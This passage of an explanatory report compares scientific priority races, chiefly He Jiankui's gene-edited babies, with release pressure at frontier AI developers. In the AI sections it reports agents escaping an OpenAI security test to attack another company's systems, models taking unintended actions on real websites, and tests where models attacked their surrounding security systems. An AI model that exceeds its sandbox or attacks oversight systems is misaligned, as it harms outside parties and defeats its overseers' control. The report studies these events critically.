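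We also don't know how many breaches went undetected. Journalists exposed both known cases, after rumours had spread among scientists. The official inquiries at UCSF and NIH in 1977 missed facts that came out 18 years later, when Lilly's lawyers could demand notebooks and private letters and question the scientists under oath. Lilly paid for that work because the patent was valuable. If another laboratory had broken the same rule to clone a gene with no commercial use, we would probably never have heard about it.

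## He Jiankui and the first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. (His family name is He.) Like Martin Cline in 1980, he had secretly gone ahead with a treatment that most experts considered premature. Chinese investigators concluded that he had wanted personal fame and gain. There is good evidence that he wanted to be first, but very little evidence that he was racing anyone.

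### Why scientists had advised against it

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, which combines a protein that cuts DNA with a strand of RNA that guides it to a chosen sequence. When a cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters of DNA, which can disable a gene. Most gene-editing treatments change some of a patient's own cells, such as blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child can carry the change throughout the body and pass it on. Any resulting damage is an external harm, because neither the child nor later generations chose the risk.

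The technique was also unreliable in embryos. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) profiles Junjiu Huang, a stem-cell researcher in Guangzhou who in 2015 was the first to report using CRISPR on human embryos. Huang chose embryos that could not have developed into babies. Only a small fraction took up the intended change, and many gained random mutations.

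The organisers of an international summit in 2015 wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021, *Making sense of it all*). In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies was more permissive, saying trials "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria, including that they aimed to prevent a serious disease and that there was no reasonable alternative. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they were not legally binding.

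### The experiment

He Jiankui chose to edit CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Some people, mostly of European descent, carry a natural variant, Δ32, which lacks 32 letters of the gene's DNA. People with two copies of the variant resist most strains of HIV, and he hoped to give children similar protection.

*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) gives the fullest account of what He Jiankui did. In January 2017, he told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to create gene-edited babies. The application carried seven signatures from the hospital's ethics committee, whose chairman had once been a director of one of He Jiankui's companies. The hospital later said that the committee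 had never met about the project and that it suspected forgery.

A Beijing AIDS group helped He Jiankui find couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he was offering these couples treatment they could not legally get from an ordinary clinic. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, the offer also included treatment costs, care and allowances worth about $40,000 in all. Other people took blood tests in the volunteers' place to get round the ban, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019).

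At the first consent meeting, in June 2017, He Jiankui and a postdoctoral researcher took two couples through the forms in 50 minutes. Chen and colleagues found serious faults in the consent process. The form described the project as AIDS vaccine research and did not explain what could happen if the editing changed the wrong part of the DNA. He also did not tell the couples that there were safer ways to protect a child from the father's HIV. Eight couples joined, and one later withdrew.

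One woman was pregnant by April 2018 and gave birth to the twins, known as Lulu and Nana, in October. A second woman gave birth to a third gene-edited baby in 2019. An Associated Press report on Medical Xpress said that the laboratory had not told some of the medical staff that the project involved gene editing. The laboratory listed the study in a public register of trials only on 8 November 2018, after the twins' birth.

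But many people outside the team had known for months. Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, counted about 60 outsiders who knew about or suspected the work before the news broke.

### Disclosure and punishment

Ferrell had planned to announce the births a month or two after a second international summit, which opened in Hong Kong in late November 2018. Under his plan, a journal would publish the paper and the Associated Press (AP) would have an exclusive story. But Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry in the trial register and published first. The AP then released its story, and He Jiankui's team posted videos defending the work.

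On 28 November he presented his data at the summit and revealed the second pregnancy. The organisers called the procedure irresponsible. In January 2019 investigators from Guangdong province said that he had used a fake ethics certificate and evaded supervision, and his university dismissed him the same day. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lesser sentences. According to *Human genome editing*, all three pleaded guilty. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

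### Why the editing was unsafe

The twins did not receive the natural variant. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so adding or removing letters scrambles everything after that point unless the number is a multiple of three. Removing 15 letters leaves the rest readable but removes five amino acids from the protein. The table lists the edits described in *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

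| | One copy of CCR5 | Other copy | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with two natural variants | 32 letters missing | 32 letters missing | Resistance to most strains of HIV |
| Nana | 1 letter added | 4 letters missing | Probably disables the protein, but nobody had tested it |
| Lulu | Unchanged | 15 letters missing | No reliable protection, because one copy still works |

Even Nana's edits were new to medicine. Wang and Yang (2019) point out in *Gene-edited babies* that the shortened protein made by the Δ32 variant may itself contribute to resistance, so other ways of disabling the gene may not protect people as well. CCR5 also helps the immune system, and mice without it are more vulnerable to several viruses. Surveys had found no Chinese person with two copies of Δ32, so nobody knew how such a change would affect a Chinese child. He Jiankui's team had checked for side effects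 in mice by comparing four tissues and running two simple behaviour tests.

Another problem was mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different edits. This can happen when the editing protein keeps cutting after the first cell has divided, or reaches only some of the cells. Before implantation, the team removed three to five cells from each embryo and read their DNA. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carried a harmful change, a sample of five cells would miss it 59% of the time, even with a perfect test. The team also knew that its edits were often incomplete, because 12 of the 19 edited embryos it tested still contained unedited copies of CCR5.

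CRISPR can also cut DNA at the wrong place, which is called an off-target effect. The resulting changes are hard to recognise when only a few cells are available, because a laboratory must copy the DNA many times before reading the whole genome, and the copying introduces errors that look like mutations. The team also tried to check for them by growing stem cells from one edited embryo, but Wang and Yang say it needed several stem cell lines, from both edited and unedited embryos. Cuts in the right place can also remove or rearrange long stretches of DNA, and no single method detects all such damage. Chen and colleagues state that the twins did acquire off-target changes, while Wang and Yang say only that the evidence of safety was unreliable.

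The children had almost nothing to gain in return. Doctors can wash HIV out of a man's sperm before fertilisation with a very high success rate, and He Jiankui's team did this for its volunteers. The editing could therefore only protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which most people can avoid by simpler precautions. He Jiankui reported that the twins were healthy at birth, but this is little evidence of whether infections or cancers might appear decades later.

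Some of the missing checks would have required little except time. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* points out that the team could have frozen the embryos, made the same edits in other cells and tested whether those cells resisted HIV. The team may have skipped this step because they were in a hurry, but carelessness or overconfidence could also explain it.

### Evidence that he wanted to be first

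He Jiankui's documents show that he cared about the historical importance of the work. In his March 2017 ethics application, he predicted a great achievement in science and medicine, compared it to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and noted that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. Regalado's story, reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2019), quotes the team as hoping to stand out in an increasingly competitive global pursuit of gene editing. This is the most direct evidence that they were thinking about competition. But applicants have to make their project sound important, and the phrase doesn't mention any other team.

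The IVF comparison may also explain why He Jiankui expected forgiveness. Robert Edwards faced strong criticism when he announced the first IVF birth in 1978, but he received the Nobel Prize in 2010. AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) gives this as an example of a bad beginning that turned out well. It also quotes Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, as saying that He Jiankui "apparently believed that he was a hero".

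Shortly before the announcement, in AP's *Gene-edited babies in China*, he described a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example". He clearly knew he would be first, but he was also claiming to meet a higher standard than priority. A text message obtained by Cohen is stronger evidence that he was seeking priority. It shows he had decided to announce the births around 20 November, a week before the summit and before any journal had accepted a paper. Ferrell and the laboratory were alarmed and asked Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford University, to intervene. Quake tried to persuade him to wait.

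Colleagues disagreed about his motives. Steve Lombardi, a consultant who had helped him look for investors, thought he probably wanted "to make a splash". Ferrell did not think wealth motivated him, except as a way to bring about change.

He Jiankui has since admitted that he rushed. In a January 2019 email he wrote that he had "pushed too quickly" into the trial without open discussion with regulators, scientists and the public. When NPR (2023) asked him about the experiment four years later, he said, "I did it too quickly", but would not say what he meant. He gave no reason for the hurry in either statement, and he made both after his disgrace, when impatience was easier to admit than bad faith.

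The official finding that He Jiankui acted in "pursuit of personal fame and gain" is weaker evidence of his motives than it looks. The public report did not name the investigators or include any documents, and blaming one man's ambition suited the university and the authorities that had funded and promoted him. The court later said much the same about his motives. His guilty plea to practising medicine illegally supports the court's account of what he did, but it does not establish why he did it.

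### Other explanations

**National ambition.** He Jiankui returned to China in 2012 with a reported $6 million in start-up funding from a Shenzhen programme to attract scientists. State television later profiled him for a DNA-sequencing machine that supposedly outperformed Western ones. When news of the babies broke, the *People's Daily* website published an article celebrating a "historical breakthrough", then deleted it. Chen and colleagues argue that official enthusiasm encouraged researchers to pursue daring "world firsts". That enthusiasm probably gave He reason to expect praise at home, but it doesn't explain why he broke the rules when many other Chinese scientists with similar funding did not. Over 100 Chinese scientists publicly called the work "crazy".

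Enthusiasm for gene editing in China has continued since He's experiment. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a young girl in Shanghai who died in March 2025, days after an experimental gene-editing treatment that would not have affected her descendants. The hospital had approved the treatment before seeing test results that showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. A year later, Chinese media hailed the case as "a world-class breakthrough" without mentioning her death.

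In August 2017, He Jiankui asked Lombardi to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism", based in China or Thailand. A year later he discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York. Chen and colleagues add that he hid his interests in genetics companies from the couples he recruited. But Ferrell recalled that He Jiankui kept embryo editing away from his main company because he thought it would harm the business, and he backed out of the investor meetings in January 2018. His interest in money is hard to separate from his interest in being first, since the first successful birth would also have been excellent advertising for a clinic.

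He Jiankui may well have believed that his experiment would help families. He looked for couples who had suffered discrimination because of HIV and wanted to spare their children the same experience. But if helping families had been his main aim, we would expect him to have chosen an inherited disease that parents could not otherwise avoid, and to have told couples about the alternatives. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, warned him by email that the project met no real medical need and was feeding fear of HIV.

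**Foreign scientists.** Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, was present at a consent meeting and later defended the work. Quake advised against the experiment but wrote "that's quite an achievement!" when he heard about the pregnancy. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, said he spent at least half an hour angrily explaining why the plan was wrong, then assumed he had stopped it. Greely (2019) lists several academics who had hints or direct knowledge and said nothing publicly. Stanford later cleared three of its researchers of wrongdoing. This silence helps explain why nobody stopped the project, and Chen and colleagues note that there was no obvious body to report it to. But most of the advice was discouraging, and some of it came after He Jiankui had implanted embryos.

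He Jiankui read the National Academies' report as permission. His ethics statement cited it as justification, according to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*, and at a dinner on the eve of the Hong Kong summit he told the organisers, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?* (Dickenson and Darnovsky, 2019) suggests that permissive signals from American and British scientists may have led him to expect a welcome. Richard Hynes, who helped write the report, replied to this kind of criticism that it was "straining the facts" to read any licence into it. The dates partly support Hynes. Investigators traced the project to June 2016, eight months before the report appeared, so the report cannot have given He Jiankui the idea, though it could have reassured him.

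### Whether he had a rival

A scientist can want to be first without competing against anyone. If He Jiankui cut his tests short because of a race, he must at least have feared that someone else would create gene-edited babies before he did.

Several other Chinese groups had edited non-viable embryos, and one had targeted CCR5. In 2017 an American team reported correcting a disease gene in embryos, with no intention of starting a pregnancy. None of the published accounts identifies another group that was preparing to implant edited embryos at the time.

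He Jiankui's own behaviour doesn't settle the question. In 2017 he presented his work on CCR5 in animals and non-viable embryos at two American meetings, which would have been risky if he thought a competitor was about to copy it. He hid the human trial from both audiences, but he also had to hide it from regulators. After the twins were born, he was prepared to wait weeks before telling the public, even though a rival could have spoiled his claim to be first by making an announcement in that time.

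He could still have feared a competitor he didn't know about. Structural biologists hurry even when they only expect rivals, and CRISPR was cheap enough for many laboratories to use. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he too wanted to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene. His plan makes the fear more believable, but Rebrikov spoke after the scandal, and perhaps because of it, so the plan does not show that anyone was close to doing this in 2018.

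### What one case can show

He Jiankui might have chosen a well-known gene, moved quickly and sought publicity whether he wanted fame, a clinic, national honour or an end to stigma, so his behaviour does little to distinguish these motives. Personal ambition is the best-supported explanation for his decision to go ahead, because he expressed it before the scandal and it fits his plans for the announcement. But nobody can test whether he would have waited without the prospect of being first.

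Other scientists' restraint doesn't rule out a harmful incentive, because an incentive can make a rare disaster much more likely without visibly affecting most people. Suppose 500 laboratories could have made the attempt, and the prize for being first raised each one's chance of trying from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. The expected number of attempts would rise from 0.1 to 1, and about 499 laboratories would still hold back. However, we could also see one attempt while the other laboratories held back if the incentive did nothing and one scientist had unusually poor judgement.

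The Center for Genetics and Society's *Jiankui He* quotes the historian Ben Hurlbut as saying that He Jiankui was "acting in line with" a scientific culture that prizes provocative research and celebrity. Testing that claim would require a count of risky projects, including those that scientists considered and dropped, in fields that reward firsts heavily and in fields that don't, but no such count exists.

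### After prison, and the new companies

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and announced a laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapies for rare diseases. In 2023 Hong Kong granted him a visa, then cancelled it over suspected false statements. That year a private university in Wuhan appointed him to run an institute of genetic medicine, and he proposed research on editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease, using mice and non-viable human embryos. Before an interview published in January 2025, he asked Connolly to introduce him as a "gene editing pioneer" (*‘They don’t want me to rise again’*, Connolly, 2025).

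Private companies have since taken up the idea. In 2025 Manhattan Genomics, a start-up founded by Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, announced plans to correct disease-causing mutations in embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, said that October that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In May 2025, before either company was widely known, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and firms called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

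In *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, Tangermann (2026) reported in June that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and that other scientists feared where this might lead. Newer editing tools can change a DNA letter without cutting both strands, which avoids some of the damage that CRISPR-Cas9 can cause, but mosaicism and off-target changes remain possible. The new companies say they will start with research, and they work far more openly than He Jiankui did. But they also know of each other, and their investors may want one of them to be first.

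## What is known about launch pressure at frontier AI developers

Employees, journalists and California's attorney general have accused frontier AI developers of putting speed ahead of safety. The most specific claim that competition reduced safety testing comes from a 2025 newspaper report about OpenAI that relied on anonymous sources. But in 2026 OpenAI paused training and delayed a model while it improved its safeguards. Much of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, so we can't use it to rank the companies.

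The evidence varies in quality. Companies' own documents are most convincing when they reveal something embarrassing and least convincing when they describe how careful the company is. Employees who speak under their own names risk their reputations, but they may see only one part of the company. Anonymous employees can speak more freely, but outsiders can't check who they are or what they want. The claims in a lawsuit are, at first, only one side's allegations.

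### How fast models come out

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every two weeks. This rate doesn't show how long Google tested each model, because a company that tests four models at a time can release one every two weeks while testing each for eight weeks. One model from this period, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at first open only to selected users, so a count of releases can include models that most people can't use yet.

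A company changing its release dates because of a rival is better evidence of a race. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that was unusually cheap to use. In response, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would release some models sooner. But he didn't mention cutting any tests, and a company can launch a finished model early without skipping any.

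### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. They said OpenAI had recently given its staff and other testers just days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report on Investing.com.

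The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing of GPT-4, released in 2023, took six months, while testers had only days for the newer o3. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing the models at the time called the change "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

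The sources also made two complaints about how OpenAI tested:

- OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make its models more dangerous by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on specialised data. For example, a tester might fine-tune a model on biology to see whether it could then help to make a weapon. The sources said OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.
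- OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model, and then kept developing the model before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that there was no standard requirement for tests such as fine-tuning. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated safety policy.

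Automation could plausibly make testing much shorter without making it less thorough, for example if software can now run in two days the tests that once took ten people three months. Hill and Stein's survey of scientists left a similar question open, because scientists with a likely rival planned to finish much sooner but skip hardly any checks.

Automation is a weaker answer to the complaint about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning needs specially prepared data and often outside experts. OpenAI's published safety report on o3-mini, an earlier model, mentioned a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o. This supports the sources' account of what OpenAI had tested, but their explanation that OpenAI was trying to keep up with competitors relies on their word.

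Even employees may not know how much testing a model received. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. This is a reason to be cautious about any single insider's account, whether alarming or reassuring.

### Late and missing safety reports

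Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025 several reports were late or never published. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published the model's first card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card the following month.

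Anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its test report to see whether the report was late. But the dates don't show whether the tests were thorough or finished on time. A late report does prevent outside experts from examining the results before people start using the model. The delay could result from a hurried launch or from the company giving little priority to paperwork.

### The clause about rivals

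Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that dangerous models need. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The version it published in April 2025 allows for the possibility that another company will release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to do four things first:

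- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
- judge that the change would add little to the overall danger of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the subject under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the extra risk that one more model adds. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals all the help they want with a certain kind of attack, strict safeguards on a second, equally capable model would prevent few attacks but would still inconvenience honest users.

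The argument is weaker if the second model is more capable, easier to use or better known than the first. It also lets the least careful company influence the others' safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 20, OpenAI could lower its own to 30 and still be more protective. The public announcement would let outsiders object, but OpenAI would judge whether the drop was safe.

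The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a provision similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Companies wrote these clauses themselves, which is strong evidence that they foresaw competition weakening their safeguards, but the clauses don't show that any company has lowered its safeguards for this reason. OpenAI's long public statements about its Astra model in August and September 2026 describe tighter requirements and do not invoke the clause. The company was rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may change.

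A company can also loosen its framework without referring to a rival. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

### What employees say

Mills (2026) reported in a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the dangers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

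Two dozen is a large number for a report based on anonymous sources, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried are probably the most willing to talk to a journalist. The fear about profits is also a prediction about what executives will do. Mills reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release, so at that point they were holding these models back.

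Some employees have spoken publicly about speed. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment), wrote on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". His remark carries more weight than an anonymous one because he was describing his own field and employer. He was writing about the pace of development in general, and didn't say that Anthropic had shortened a particular test to beat a competitor.

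In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The reported dispute is about how the researchers communicated, including with an outside evaluator, not about a hurried launch. It could still make launch pressure harder to study, since employees who are afraid to disagree are less likely to report a skipped test, and the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

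### Whether California alleges haste

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after AI agents in one of its security tests got onto the internet and attacked another company's systems. Most of his case concerns poor safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

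But Bonta also alleges haste. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and accuses OpenAI of continuing experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also wrote in a newsletter that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint's opening summary, he blames OpenAI's own priorities and mentions no rival.

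Bonta makes these claims "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives some support to one of them. In it, the company acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or other use in which models had access to tools. This confirms a gap in the safeguards but not its cause, which could have been hurry, the cost of monitoring or a mistaken judgement about which work was dangerous.

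The suit also alleges harm outside the company. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The alleged harm occurred during testing, before any launch. Longer testing would not necessarily have made the public safer, because testing a dangerous model requires its own precautions.

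### Models that companies held back

OpenAI publicly slowed down in the summer of 2026. It paused some training after the attack, and soon afterwards its own tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. The table combines OpenAI's August statement and *Path to Astra* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

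| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, expanded safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold |
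| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra's hacking abilities critical, judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and said only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced hacking features |

Under OpenAI's framework, a critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The delay of OpenAI's Astra model may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

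Organisations often slow down after an accident, as Texas Tech did after its explosion, so OpenAI's training pause after the attack is only modest evidence of restraint. The delay to Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on a test result and Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's framework, written in advance, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and the company seems to have followed that rule even with rivals close behind.

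OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, 25 days after its first public warning. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help in one set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Another test was designed to draw models away from their assigned task and into attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

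These are large improvements on OpenAI's own tests, but they don't show how much the delay contributed, because OpenAI compared Astra with an older model rather than with Astra before the extra work. The comparison also can't show whether another month would have uncovered a serious problem. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided that the model had met it.

Outsiders have since gained more access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the evaluator METR, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors who see the work as it happens could notice if a launch date starts to shorten the tests, and could report it if they are free to publish what they find.

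Anthropic has described similar restraint. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson did not say how long the delay lasted, so it is hard to judge how much it set the company back. In October, after finding that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

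A model withheld from customers can still affect the race between developers, because engineers can use it to write code and run research, which may help the company build its next model sooner. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### What caution costs

Theorists who model races usually have to guess how much speed a competitor gains by dropping a precaution, but OpenAI has published one relevant figure. In its August statement, it estimated that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored, though the share varied a lot from task to task. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million on computing for monitored work would pay about $20 million more for the monitoring. A competitor without monitoring could spend that money on research, and the temptation to skip monitoring would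 be greatest where computing power is scarce.

OpenAI also wrote that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, describes a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and said that OpenAI's own pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities, which suggests that the company thinks present incentives favour speed.

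Company leaders know better than outsiders how a delay would affect their company. They also have reasons to emphasise competition, because blaming rivals makes their own shortcuts look unavoidable and supports the case for rules that would slow those rivals too. Their statements about competition are good evidence that they feel the pressure, but not that it has changed how they test models.

### What nobody has counted

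Only some of the evidence of haste also blames rivals.

| Evidence | Kind of source | What it suggests about haste | Whether it blames rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Named executive | Some releases came forward | Yes |
| Financial Times on OpenAI, April 2025 | Anonymous sources | Testing shrank from months to days | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Company document | Safeguards could be weaker in future | Yes |
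| Hubinger, September 2026 | Named employee | Development is outpacing safety work | No |
| California's complaint, November 2026 | Court filing | OpenAI put rapid development first | Not in its opening paragraphs |
| Mills, November 2026 | Anonymous sources | Executives may put profits first | Not directly |

No public dataset links competitive pressure to how thoroughly companies test their models. Release dates are public and many models come with a safety report, but companies don't routinely disclose when testing began, how many hours it took, which tests they dropped or whether the launch date moved. To check whether companies test less when they expect a competing launch, researchers would need those facts for many models, along with a record of what each company believed its rivals were about to release.

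Even with those records, the comparison would be difficult. Researchers have used similar quality measures for protein structures for decades, while AI tests change every few months as they become too easy for new models. A company might also spend less time on a model and release it quickly because it is a small update. Researchers would have to compare models that posed similar risks.

The California case could produce some of the missing records. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If the suit goes far enough, his lawyers may be able to demand internal schedules and question employees under oath, as Eli Lilly's lawyers did in the insulin case.

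## How AI release races differ from scientific priority races

Researchers have measured how racing affects scientists, but nobody can yet measure whether AI companies test less when a rival is about to launch. How far the evidence from science applies to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of race are. They differ in what the winner gets, who can check the work, who gets hurt, and what counts as finishing.

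### Training, internal use and release

Scientists finish a race by publishing, which at once earns them credit, lets others check the work and gives rivals the finding. An AI company trains a model, uses it internally and may then release it to the public, all in separate steps. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Staff may also use versions of public models with fewer safety filters than customers get.

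In an AI race, releasing a model is the step most like publishing a paper. It brings customers and attention, lets outsiders look for faults and shows rivals what is possible. But a released model might help a criminal break into a computer network, whereas publishing a protein structure rarely endangers anyone.

Training is more like the experiment itself. Smallpox virus could escape from the Birmingham laboratory whether or not anyone published the results. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. (Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic.)

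METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release is not enough, because the model can do harm earlier, while a company is training or using it. Pre-release tests suit products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars and toys.

Science has no close equivalent to an AI company's internal use of an unreleased model. A laboratory can keep a new technique to itself and use it to win the next race, but its scientists get no credit until they publish something. An AI company may gain more from a model by not releasing it. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, points out that companies can use internal models to automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest employees, without regulators or competitors seeing it.

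*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that AI companies often fix problems that the public finds in released models, but outsiders don't hold them to account for how they use models internally. Drug companies, by contrast, must send US regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing. California requires AI developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what developers should disclose about the models.

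### Feature by feature

Nobody has measured the effects in the last column, which follow from the arguments below the table.

| Feature | Priority race in science | Release race in AI | Effect on risk-taking in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Credit, which leads to jobs and grants | Revenue, investment and strategic position, as well as prestige | More |
| Second place | 44% of the pair's citations in protein-structure races | Unknown, but the runner-up can still sell its model | Less, unless companies expect the winner to take everything |
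| Number of contests | One discovery | One release after another | Could be either |
| Rivals' progress | Mostly hidden | Public rankings of released models, but internal models hidden | Probably more when rivals are close |
| Team | A small group under a principal investigator | A large firm with safety staff, lawyers and investors | Less, if safety staff can delay a launch |
| Outside checking | Readers can examine the published work | Users see how a model behaves but little of how the company trained or tested it | More |
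| People harmed | Mostly other researchers | Users and people who never use the model | More |
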